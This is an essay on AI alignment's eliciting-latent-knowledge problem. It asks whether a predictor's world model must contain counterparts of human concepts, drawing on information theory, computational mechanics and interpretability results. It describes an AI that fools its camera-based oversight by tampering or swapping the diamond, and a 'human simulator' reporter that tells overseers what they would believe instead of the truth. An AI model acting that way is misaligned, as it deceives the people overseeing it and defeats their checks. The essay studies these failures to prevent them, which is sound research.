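# World models with no counterpart for human concepts, and whether a faithful translator must exist

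## The predictor, the translator and the question

Engineers can train an AI system to forecast observations, such as the next frames of a video, without telling it what the world contains. Training rewards only accurate forecasts. The system builds up some description of the world as it trains, and that description may use concepts such as chairs and people, or atoms, or something nobody has a word for. The people who use the system mostly care about the world rather than the video, and they ask about it in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is in the room or whether this is the same chair as before. Answering from the system's internal workings requires translating its description into human concepts. Whether such a translation must exist, and what to make of it if it doesn't, is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

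A predictor is a trained model that forecasts observations. Its internal state, S, is the set of numbers it computes and holds while making a forecast. A model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. This is the computer science sense of the word; philosophers use it for the study of what reality is like (Pärnpuu, 2016, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*). A human concept has a counterpart in a predictor if some feature of S carries the same information and plays a similar part in the forecasts.

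### The vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the actuators to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. At the AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure tries action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video scores well.

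However, the video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and a search that includes plans too complicated for people to follow may well choose one of these. Extra cameras help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on them because they want methods that work even in the worst case, where a plan is sophisticated enough to get round whatever sensors the owner has installed.

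Christiano and colleagues are hopeful because the predictor had to get the video right. Suppose the camera shows a diamond only because a robber has propped a picture in front of the lens. A forecast that is right for the right reason has to depend, somewhere in the computation, on the robber and the picture. They therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, using quotation marks and giving informal criteria for the word rather than a definition. They call the task of getting such facts out of the predictor "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, where "latent" means not visible in the observations. The argument applies only if the theft makes some difference to the forecast.

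A reporter is any procedure that reads the internal state and answers human questions. The simplest way to get one is to add a second output to the predictor, let it share all the computation that infers what is happening, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault, so that human labellers understand everything that happens. The developers hope the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over and the labellers no longer understand.

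Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A faithful translator, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, gives the answers that the predictor's own model of the situation implies. A human simulator says what a person who saw the forecast video would believe. The two agree when people can see what happened, but differ over a theft that nobody could detect. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds. Nothing in the training data favours the faithful translator, and if the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits their labels better because it copies the mistake.

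### Two models and the route between them

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, so that they can say exactly what the faithful translator does. A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on some wire, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the rules determine the probability of every combination of values, so anyone who learns a few of the values can in principle work out how likely the others are, although the calculation may be far too large to do in practice.

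The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. The human also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. Nobody involved thinks a real neural network is this tidy. The argument for simplifying is that if a reporter fails in a simple case, we have no reason to trust it in a messier one.

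Translation then means computing the human's nodes from the predictor's. The human might have one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translation is easy in this case because the translator can loop over the points, find the diamond, check which of the human's options covers its coordinates, and set the human's node to that option.

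Earlier in 2021 Christiano, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, had written the two reporters as two functions, and the notation brings out a difference between them that is easy to miss. Let s′ be a course of events as the predictor models it and s a course of events as the human models it. Let O′(s′) and O(s) be the videos that each would produce. The faithful translator applies a map c that takes s′ straight to the matching s. The human simulator goes by way of the video:

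c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Let REAL′ be the predictor's version of a cat in the room, and FAKE′ its version of a hacked camera showing a cat. The map c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The map c* produces the video and then returns whichever of the human's stories would best explain it, so it sends both to REAL.

The map c* can be defined for any predictor, as long as the human's model gives the video some chance of occurring. It needs only the human's model and the predictor's output, which is in a format that the model and the predictor share by construction. There is no guarantee that the map c exists for every predictor. Christiano assumes that the human's model is rich enough for an intended map to make sense.

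In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest why c might exist. They describe translation as two steps, from the predictor's model to reality and then from reality to the human's model. Both models forecast well, so each presumably corresponds in some way to reality. But in the same footnote, the researchers admit that they cannot specify exactly what these functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist."

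They carry on without an answer, which is reasonable for their purposes. They propose a way of training a reporter and then look for a case that defeats it, and this requires only cases where the right translation is obvious. In an earlier post, Christiano has the same hunch that any two reasonable ways of modelling the world ought to have a mapping between them, and he suggests that working out why one believes this might help in finding the mapping. But this hunch is far from an argument. Good forecasts connect a predictor's model to reality only where reality affects the forecasts. The step from reality to human concepts may also fail, since some of those concepts may not refer to anything definite. Even where both steps work, the combined function could be extremely complicated.

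### How far apart two ontologies could be

Christiano and colleagues call one part of ELK "ontology identification". In this part, the predictor does contain a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human's, and the difficulty is to work out how. They describe several ways the two models might differ.

The most familiar example is a predictor that works at a lower level of physics than people do. People might think about rigid bodies and fluids while the predictor models atoms in empty space, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the predictor uses vibrating strings. These examples are simple, but the report says such cases probably won't happen often. It also expects translation to be comparatively easy in them, because one can trace how the predictor's structures make up the human ones.

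A predictor could also work at a higher level than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about "memes and sociology" without reference to what individual humans want or believe. They assume that one could still turn those principles into forecasts about individuals, and that a good predictor of this kind would be good at forecasting what individuals say. A human simulator needs exactly that ability, so the danger is that training finds the simulator instead of the real mapping.

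Their main worry is a mismatch that nobody would describe in terms of levels, because the predictor's workings might not look like abstractions to a human reader. They say they have little language for this, but they mention rules of thumb about how to think that are tangled up with beliefs about the world, and a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the structure but could not recognise a good deal of it. They acknowledge that this fits a predictor with ordinary concepts that nobody had yet decoded as well as it fits one with alien concepts.

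Training doesn't easily remove the mismatch either. One proposal is for people to adopt whatever changes to their own Bayes net would most improve their forecasts, then label the data with the improved net. Christiano and colleagues reply that the best net may drop familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". Or it may keep the nodes but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. They compare this to aliens giving people the source code of the universe and a program that renders it as video. The true correspondence between the code and everyday life might "click into place" once someone found it, but it might not. They say they want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence, whatever the net.

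### Where the problem came from

The problem was first raised about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its model of the world, and which later replaces that model with a better one. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of holding a region at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no reference to atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

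De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one. If U scores the old states, then U∘φ (apply φ first, then U) scores the new ones. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. A search program looked for maps in both directions that made the models match as closely as possible in how actions change the state and in what the agent senses. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end, as one would hope. It mapped the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with probability about one half each, so when the agent is in that middle cell, the old model's question of which inner cell it occupies has no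 definite answer.

The corridor example is an easy case because its two models are nearly identical. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. A search for the closest map will return a map for any pair of models, even when the closest one is bad.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) poses a version of the problem with an even simpler goal. It asks for the specification of an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a precise physical definition (carbon atoms, each bound to four others), but Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties that remain. People might not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they might know and still be unable to find it inside the agent's model. The vault owner faces the second difficulty too.

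The argument for the second trouble uses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory inputs and favours the simple ones that have predicted well. The final output of such a program is intelligible because it has to match the webcam's data, but the rest of the program need not be. According to Arbital, no general rule leads from an arbitrary successful predictor to a statement about diamonds. Its extreme example is a program that predicts well by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and guesses the next bit. To count diamonds, a reader would have to decode the universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, find its concept of diamond "(if any)", and hope it had already counted them. Few people expect a trained network to look like that, but the example is still hard to answer as an objection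 to any universal method of translation.

Allowing only models written in terms that people already understand doesn't guarantee that human concepts will be easy to find in them. In an example on Arbital, an agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it settles on the simplest such hypothesis that fits, which is a gigantic computer made of atoms that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The diamonds that people care about are now inside the simulation, in a format nobody chose, so the problem of finding them remains.

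Christiano and colleagues credit this earlier work but change the setting. They ask about one model trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors) rather than an agent that keeps revising its outlook. They also assume less about whether the model's internals resemble a world model, and they want answers only to questions that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. ARC summarized the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

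Most later formal work is about choosing the right reporter and assumes that one exists. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct, because the trained system could always be simulating whoever gave the feedback. Their proof assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and they leave open what an honest reply would be when a question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the system's model.

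### Four cases

When someone asks a predictor a plain question, there are four possibilities. The answer may be absent because the internal state is the same whether the truth is yes or no, so no reporter could read the answer off it. The state may determine the answer, but nobody can find the translation, or running it would take more resources than anyone has. There may be no answer, in the predictor's terms or anyone else's, because the question assumes something false or relies on a distinction that doesn't exist in the world. Or the answer may be present, with a faithful translator that can be found. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions on a model's concepts that would guarantee this last case.

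## The view that a good predictor can lose a human concept entirely

If S is exactly the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, any reporter that reads only S is wrong in one of the two situations. A larger reporter, more training data or a cleverer search for a translator wouldn't help. According to this view, this can happen even when the predictor's forecasts are as good as possible.

### When a state determines an answer

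Let Q be the right answer to some question. A function from the predictor's state S to Q exists exactly when no two situations the predictor might face share a state but have different answers. If two did, the function would need two values for one input. Otherwise, a table listing each state with its answer is such a function. The condition guarantees only that the function exists, since the table might be astronomically long and nobody might know how to fill it in. It doesn't guarantee that the concept has a counterpart, which must play a similar part in the forecasts as well as carry the same information.

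Often the state will settle the answer in some situations and leave it open in others. Conditional entropy measures how much is left open. If a particular state leaves a probability p that the answer is yes, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. H(Q|S) is the average of this quantity over all states, weighted by how often each state occurs. It is zero exactly when the function exists, ignoring situations with probability zero.

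The leftover uncertainty, H(Q|S), sets a minimum error rate for the reporter. By Fano's inequality, the error rate e of any reporter on a yes/no question satisfies h(e) ≥ H(Q|S). Since h(0.11) is about 0.5, half a bit of leftover uncertainty means that any reporter gets at least about 11% of its answers wrong, however much computation it uses. The lowest achievable error rate can be higher than this bound. If half the states determine the answer and the other half leave it at even odds, the average uncertainty is still half a bit, but the best reporter is wrong 25% of the time.

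These averages hide rare events. If a theft happens in one situation out of a thousand, the uncertainty about theft is only about 0.011 bits before anyone looks at S. A predictor whose state contains no information about theft would therefore score 0.011 bits, which looks almost perfect, and a reporter that always replied "the diamond is safe" would be right 99.9% of the time. In the vault, a search for plans with good-looking videos might find exactly those rare situations. It makes more sense to compare H(Q|S) with H(Q), the uncertainty before reading the state, and to compute both over the situations people will ask about.

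### Two balls and a scratch

Two balls, identical except that one has a scratch, roll towards each other along a line, each at speed 1. The scratch is equally likely to be on either ball. At time 0 one ball is at position 0 and the other is at position 10. They meet at position 5 at time 5 and bounce, swapping velocities because their masses are equal. At time 8 one ball is at position 2, heading left, and the other is at position 8, heading right. The camera records the scratch only in the first frame, because the scratch faces the wall after that.

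A predictor that keeps only the positions and velocities of the balls forecasts every later frame perfectly, since the scratch never appears again. At time 8, its state consists of the positions 2 and 8 and the velocities −1 and +1, whichever ball has the scratch. If someone then asks whether the ball at 2 is the scratched one, H(Q|S) is one bit, and no reporter can do better than a coin toss. A person who saw the first frame and knows that the balls bounce can answer. If the scratch was on the left-hand ball, that ball is now at 2. Labelling the balls A and B inside the predictor wouldn't help, because the labels could show that the ball at 2 started at 0 but not which ball had the scratch.

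A small change to the example gives a different kind of absence. Remove the scratch, and ask whether the ball at 2 is the ball that started at 0. If the balls bounced, it is. If they were on parallel tracks that look like a single line from where the camera stands, they went past each other and it isn't. The two videos are identical in every frame. No predictor could learn the answer from the video, and no person who watched it could work it out, because the answer was never in the data. A camera above the tracks would have supplied it. (With identical quantum particles, there may be no fact about which is which for any camera to record.)

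A perfect fake in the vault is more like the scratched ball than the unscratched ones. The predictor receives the sequence of actions as input, including any that swap the diamond. But if no later frame depends on which stone sits on the pedestal, the predictor's state can drop the difference after the swap without making its forecasts worse. The argument from Christiano and colleagues that a predictor must register tampering therefore doesn't apply here.

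### One snapshot or the whole history

Whether a state contains an answer can also depend on which numbers count as the state. Models of water and air often store the density and velocity at fixed points in space, without tracking individual parcels of fluid. Imagine a ring-shaped channel 12 metres round, full of water that has the same density everywhere and now flows at 1 metre per second. Was the water now passing a marker on the far side of the ring six seconds ago? If a pump has kept the water moving at that speed the whole time, it was, because it has travelled 6 metres. If the pump started only three seconds ago and brought still water up to speed at once, the water at the marker has travelled only 3 metres, a quarter of the way round. The present densities and velocities are the same in both cases, so the question can't be answered from a snapshot of the model.

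However, the model has computed a snapshot for every earlier moment too. Anyone who has the whole sequence of velocities u(x, t) can follow a parcel from its starting point by solving

dx/dt = u(x, t)

Following a parcel means moving a short distance at the velocity stored for its place and time, looking up the velocity at the new place, and repeating. Oceanographers use this method with velocity fields from ocean models to trace the spread of plastic and aircraft debris. It is less accurate on a coarse grid, and real parcels mix with their neighbours until the question makes little sense. Over six seconds in the ring, though, the question can be answered from the sequence of velocity fields, but not from a single snapshot.

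The claim that a concept is missing from a predictor's "internal state" is incomplete without a definition of that state. The state could be only what the predictor carries forward from one frame to the next, or everything it has computed since the video began, possibly including the frames themselves. Under the broader definition, even the two-ball predictor's state contains a record of the scratch.

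Which reading is more natural depends on the model's design. Many systems compress the history of observations and actions, h, into a small latent state z = φ(h) and forecast from z alone. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) uses this as a common description of such models. The narrow reading fits these systems. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, refer back to stored results for every earlier part of the input, so the broad reading is harder to dismiss for them.

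### What a forecast requires a model to remember

The two-ball predictor was built to make a point, and one could reasonably ask whether it is a freak. A body of theory called computational mechanics suggests that it isn't. As *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* recounts, Crutchfield and Young worked out a procedure for finding the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible. Take every possible past, meaning every sequence of observations up to now, and put two pasts in the same group when they give the same probability to every possible future:

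P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

Crutchfield and Young called these groups causal states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved that knowing the causal state is as good for forecasting as knowing the entire past. They also proved that any other grouping that forecasts equally well must subdivide the causal states, apart from pasts of probability zero. A group that mixed pasts from two causal states would blend two different forecasts, and the blend would be more uncertain than the two forecasts are on average. Causal states therefore need the least memory of any perfect predictor, measured as the entropy of the state in bits. Any equally good model that needs no more memory has the same groups under different names.

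Every later video has the same probability whether the scratch was on the left-hand ball or the right-hand ball. The two pasts therefore belong to the same causal state, and the smallest perfect predictor has to merge them. Keeping them apart would take one more bit of memory without improving any forecast. The same applies to any human concept whose value differs between two pasts that give the same probabilities to all future observations.

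Concepts about where a thing came from seem especially easy for a good predictor to lose. Whether a painting is the original, whether a chair is the one that stood here yesterday, and whether the stone on the pedestal is the one the owner bought all depend on history, and a good enough copy can leave every later frame unchanged. A good predictor does keep a concept that will show up in the observations, because the causal state is as good as the whole past for forecasting and so retains everything the past reveals about what the camera will show.

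Shalizi and Crutchfield made some assumptions that a real predictor would violate. They assumed that observations are discrete in value and time, that their statistics don't change, that probabilities are known exactly, and that forecasts use only the process's own past. The vault's predictor also receives a sequence of actions, but this probably doesn't matter, since *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a corresponding construction for forecasting one process from another.

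A bigger gap is that training may not produce the smallest perfect predictor. The theorem establishes what a perfect predictor can drop, but finer groupings forecast just as well, so a trained network could keep the scratch and lose no accuracy. Training on forecasts neither rewards nor penalizes keeping such a distinction, unless memory is scarce.

Designers sometimes deliberately limit the information a model keeps. Kim argues that a latent state is better when it keeps what its task needs and discards what interferes, not when it simply keeps more. His survey ranges from systems that learn by reconstructing pixels to ones such as MuZero, a planning system that models only what it needs to judge the value of its options. Researchers have tested what trained networks keep in practice, using networks that predict Othello moves and planetary orbits.

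The causal states are also relevant to Christiano and colleagues' worry about people adopting whichever Bayes net forecasts best. They write that, in the worst case, that net "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes." People could then use it to forecast the video, but it isn't clear how they could use it to label anything else.

This counterexample is about the model's vocabulary, and a model can lack a node for a concept while still containing the information about it. A net whose nodes describe atoms has no node for the diamond, but the positions of the carbon atoms determine where the diamond is. So the counterexample alone doesn't show that H(Q|S) is ever above zero. It is stronger when combined with the causal states, because a search that scores only forecasts doesn't reward keeping the node, and may not reward keeping the distinctions needed to rebuild it.

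### Forecasting more than one camera

Someone might reply that all this depends on giving the predictor very limited observations. Suppose the balls turn at time 12 and the scratch comes back into view. The predictor now has to remember which ball has the scratch from the first frame until time 12, or it will put the scratch on the wrong ball half the time. Shalizi and Crutchfield make the same point in a remark on their theorem. Two pasts may give the same probabilities for the next L observations and different ones after that. A model that forecasts only L steps can merge them, but one that must forecast futures of every length can't. Adding sensors has the same effect as adding time. A predictor that must forecast X-rays, chemical tests and the thief's later phone calls needs to keep far more information about the diamond than one that forecasts a single camera's images.

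Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act by maximising reward, offers a formal parallel. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) considers models that an agent uses for planning. For a chosen set of policies (rules for picking actions) and value functions (scores for how good each situation is), such a model only has to give the correct sum of the expected immediate reward and the discounted expected score of the next situation. When the set is small, many inaccurate models meet this requirement. As the set grows, fewer do, until only the true model is left.

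Grimm and colleagues also bound how quickly this happens. With n situations, a actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, and with the rewards already known, the space of models that pass has dimension at most

n(na − mk)

For 10 situations, 2 actions and 2 policies, the bound is 180 with one value function, 100 with five and 0 with ten. When the bound is 0, the agent's model must match the true one completely.

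The parallel is imperfect because the theorem starts from a fixed list of situations. If the list doesn't distinguish a scratched ball from an unscratched one, then the "true model" doesn't either, and no number of policies or value functions will bring the scratch back. Even so, the reply seems right about the direction. Wider forecasting demands do force distinctions back in, and the concepts that benefit most are those whose effects turn up in many separate observations. (Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are concepts of this kind.)

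The reply is weaker when a distinction rarely matters. Suppose the scratch comes back into view in one video out of a thousand. A predictor without the bit has to give each ball a 50% chance of being the scratched one, which adds one bit to its loss in that video, or 0.001 bits on average over all videos. Its forecasts are nearly perfect, but H(Q|S) is still one bit. Trained predictors are never perfect, and one with limited memory may predict better by using the space for something else. A concept that affects observations only occasionally might therefore be lost.

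What people do in the training data also matters. Kim restates a standard result from causal inference that a model that learns only to predict what happened need not capture what would have happened under other actions. If nobody in the training videos ever picks up a ball and turns it over, the scratch makes no difference to any training forecast, even though anyone could quickly reveal it.

Kim also separates a state that is good enough for forecasting from one that is good enough for choosing actions. Two histories can lead to the same forecast of all future observations and still differ in how much reward an action would earn. The vault owner faces this problem if the reward is the diamond itself and the observations are pictures of it. An exact belief state, which holds the probability of every hidden condition of the world given the history, would be enough for both. But real systems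 only approximate one, and perfect forecasts of the video don't require it.

### States that determine their inputs

Another objection is that the theory is correct but doesn't describe the networks people actually use. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model is almost always injective, meaning that different sequences of tokens (words and word fragments) produce different internal states at the last token. The result holds with probability one over the random choice of starting weights, and still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

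The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' final states as a function of the network's weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough that this function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights at which the distance is above zero. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different final states with probability one. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it to zero volume.

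They also looked directly for collisions, where two prompts produce the same state. They compared the states for 100,000 prompts in six language models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none.

If a transformer with these properties read the two-ball video as a sequence of tokens, its state would differ depending on which ball had the scratch, so H(Q|S) would be zero and a function from state to answer would exist. More generally, the state of such a network determines everything that the input determines. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe (a small model trained to read some quantity from the state) fails to recover something about the input. The view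 that a predictor can lose a concept would then apply to little more than cases like the unscratched balls, where the data never contained the answer.

The theorem doesn't obviously cover a video predictor. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Many video systems also compress frames before passing them to the main network, and the scratch could disappear at that stage. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that carry forward only a small latent state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says that language models are not strictly invertible, because several of their components map different vectors to the same result. The models are invertible only on the inputs they actually receive. Rounding is another gap between the theorem and real hardware, although Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models whose weights they had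 rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

Even where the theorem applies, it sets no minimum distance between two states. The states for the two scratched balls might differ only in a distant decimal place, and H(Q|S) would still fall from one bit to zero, though a little noise could erase the difference. So H(Q|S) can be zero even when the predictor makes no practical use of the distinction. This is a weakness in the measure as much as in the objection.

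The main reply to the objection is that inverting the state only gives back the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the states at every position in one layer of the network. Working from left to right, it runs the model on candidate tokens at each position and keeps the one whose state matches. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

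A reporter for the two balls could do the same. It could rebuild the first frame, find the scratch, work out that the balls bounce, and reply that the scratched ball is now at 2. The reply would be correct, but the reporter would have done all the reasoning after the first frame, and it could have worked equally well from a recording of the video.

This hardly matters for two balls, since anyone can do the reasoning, but it matters a great deal in the vault. The owner already has the first part of the video and the planned actions, and consults the predictor because it has computed the consequences of a plan that no person can follow. A reporter that starts again from the inputs discards that computation, and if it then reasons as a person would, it is a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues encountered such reporters when they considered penalising any reporter that relies on the late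 stages of the predictor's computation. A reporter can avoid that penalty by reading only the earliest stages and deriving everything again, so they proposed an extra penalty on the reporter's own computation.

Intervening on the network might separate the information it uses from information that can merely be recovered from its state. The standard method, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm and a map between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network's state. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the part of the state that supposedly holds a variable with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would under the same swap. This looks like a good test for a counterpart because it examines how a feature affects the network's output as well as what information the feature carries.

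Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task then passes the test on any network that gives the right outputs for the task, provided that the state at every layer determines the input and some milder conditions hold. In experiments, they also found matches in models that could not do the task. One task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible enough map, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models with random weights. It also matched small models that never learned the task even after full training. Sutter and colleagues point out that the proof guarantees only that a map exists, and that this map may amount to extreme overfitting.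 The proof does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

This supports the reply to injectivity, because a match that appears in a random network can't be evidence of what the network has learned. It also makes it harder to show that a concept is absent. A reader with unlimited computation could recover almost anything in the input from a transformer's state, so whether a concept counts as absent depends on how the reader is limited, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose that limit.

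They did find that how complex a map is needed changes as a network learns. One model, with 410 million parameters, began to master the task around training step 3,000. A complicated map fitted it almost perfectly from its random starting state onwards. Simpler maps reached a perfect fit only later, and a linear map, the simplest they tried on this model, came close only once training was complete.

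## The view that a faithful translator must exist

The scratch on the ball was easy to lose because it changed nothing that the predictor had to forecast. Most things people have words for do change what happens around them. A chair, for example, affects where people sit, where shadows fall and what happens to a dropped coat. If people keep a concept because it helps them anticipate events, a system that anticipates the same events well should need that concept too, or at least something that determines whether it applies. People who hold this view expect a faithful translator to exist for most ordinary questions, whatever the predictor looks like inside.

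### Learning words and forecasting speech

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the narrowing of possible meanings before they hear the word. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the possible meanings are equally likely, a yes-or-no example can at best halve their number, so five examples can single out one meaning from at most 32. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort even 100 objects into cups and non-cups. A child who gets "cup" right after five examples must have started with a very short list of candidates, and the parents must have had much the same list.

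This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence about a video predictor, because parents and children also have similar brains, bodies and needs, any of which might have shortened the list. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that separately trained neural networks converge on similar representations, which would be more direct evidence about the predictor.

Another argument starts from the people in the training data. Suppose the vault's videos have sound, and the owner sometimes walks in, looks at the pedestal and either shouts or carries on talking. To forecast the sound, the predictor's state has to contain whatever decides between the two. People talk constantly about diamonds, chairs and thieves, so a predictor that forecasts people well must track the conditions under which they say these words. Let U be what people will say in reply to a question, and let Q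 be the right answer. Then

H(Q|S) ≤ H(U|S) + H(Q|U)

The first term on the right is small if the state nearly determines what people will say. The second is small if what people say nearly always reveals the right answer. When both are small, the state nearly determines the right answer, whatever ontology the predictor uses.

The second term is the problem because people say that the diamond is safe when a thief has fooled everyone, and a state that contains only their reply contains the wrong answer. Similarly, a predictor needs a good model of villagers in 1650, but no model of witches, to forecast what those villagers would say about witches. The second term is also an average, so it can hide rare thefts. The argument shows that a good predictor of people contains the materials for a reporter, but that reporter may be a human simulator.

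The argument is stronger when people find out the truth later. If the owner sells the stone next month and the recording includes the jeweller's verdict, the predictor has to keep the theft in its state until then, just as it has to keep track of a scratch that goes out of view and later reappears. The owner could also ask for a forecast of what a jeweller would say if one came in today. But a jeweller is another sensor, and a plan that fools the camera might fool the jeweller too. If nobody ever discovers a theft, the predictor doesn't need to keep track of it to forecast what people will say.

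### Two agents with the same forecasts

The hunch behind this view is that two good models of the same world must have something in common beyond their forecasts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a simple example of two models that might seem to share little else. Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from repeated rolls of one biased die. Bob forecasts the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. They would offer roughly the same odds on any bet about the numbers. Is the bias of Alice's die somewhere in Bob's network?

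Agreement about the odds doesn't settle this, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known through his work on rival theories with identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add conditions on the latent variables, the quantities Alice and Bob use to explain what they observe. The observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂, which could be two sets of rolls or two stretches of video. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but each explains the combinations with their own latent variable.

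A latent Λ *mediates* between the two parts if they are independent given its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

The bias of a die mediates between two sets of its rolls, which means that someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set from the first.

A latent Λ′ is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle shows it. Redundancy is usually approximate in real cases, so Wentworth and Lorell require only that the remaining uncertainties, H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂), are at most some small ε.

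A natural latent is redundant and also mediates. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, considered across two well-separated regions. The temperature is redundant because either region gives the same reading. It also mediates, because once someone knows the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region carry almost no information about the motions in the other.

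The main result is that a mediator always determines a redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable, and fix any one value of Λ. The two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, are then independent, so the readings f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But the readings always agree, since both equal Λ′. Suppose Λ′ has a particular value with probability q when Λ is fixed. The probability that both readings give this value is q² because they are independent, but it is also q because they always agree. So q² = q, and q is either 0 or 1. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

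If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, however strange Bob's may be. Proving this doesn't require Alice's latent to mediate, but translating in the other direction does. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information even if they represent it differently.

The result survives small errors. Write I(X₁;X₂|Λ) for the information, in bits, that one part still gives about the other once Λ is known. It measures how far Λ falls short of mediating. Then

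H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell state a slightly simpler version, in which the total error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

### Past frames and future frames

The theorem applies quite directly to a predictor. Let X₁ be the past frames and X₂ the future frames, and let the predictor's state S take the place of Bob's latent. If the forecasts are perfect, S mediates between X₁ and X₂, because the past adds nothing to the forecast once S is known. So S must determine any concept that someone could work out from the past frames alone and also from the future frames alone.

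This matches what happened with the two balls. The guarantee covers a scratch that comes back into view, because that scratch is redundant across past and future, but not one that never comes back.

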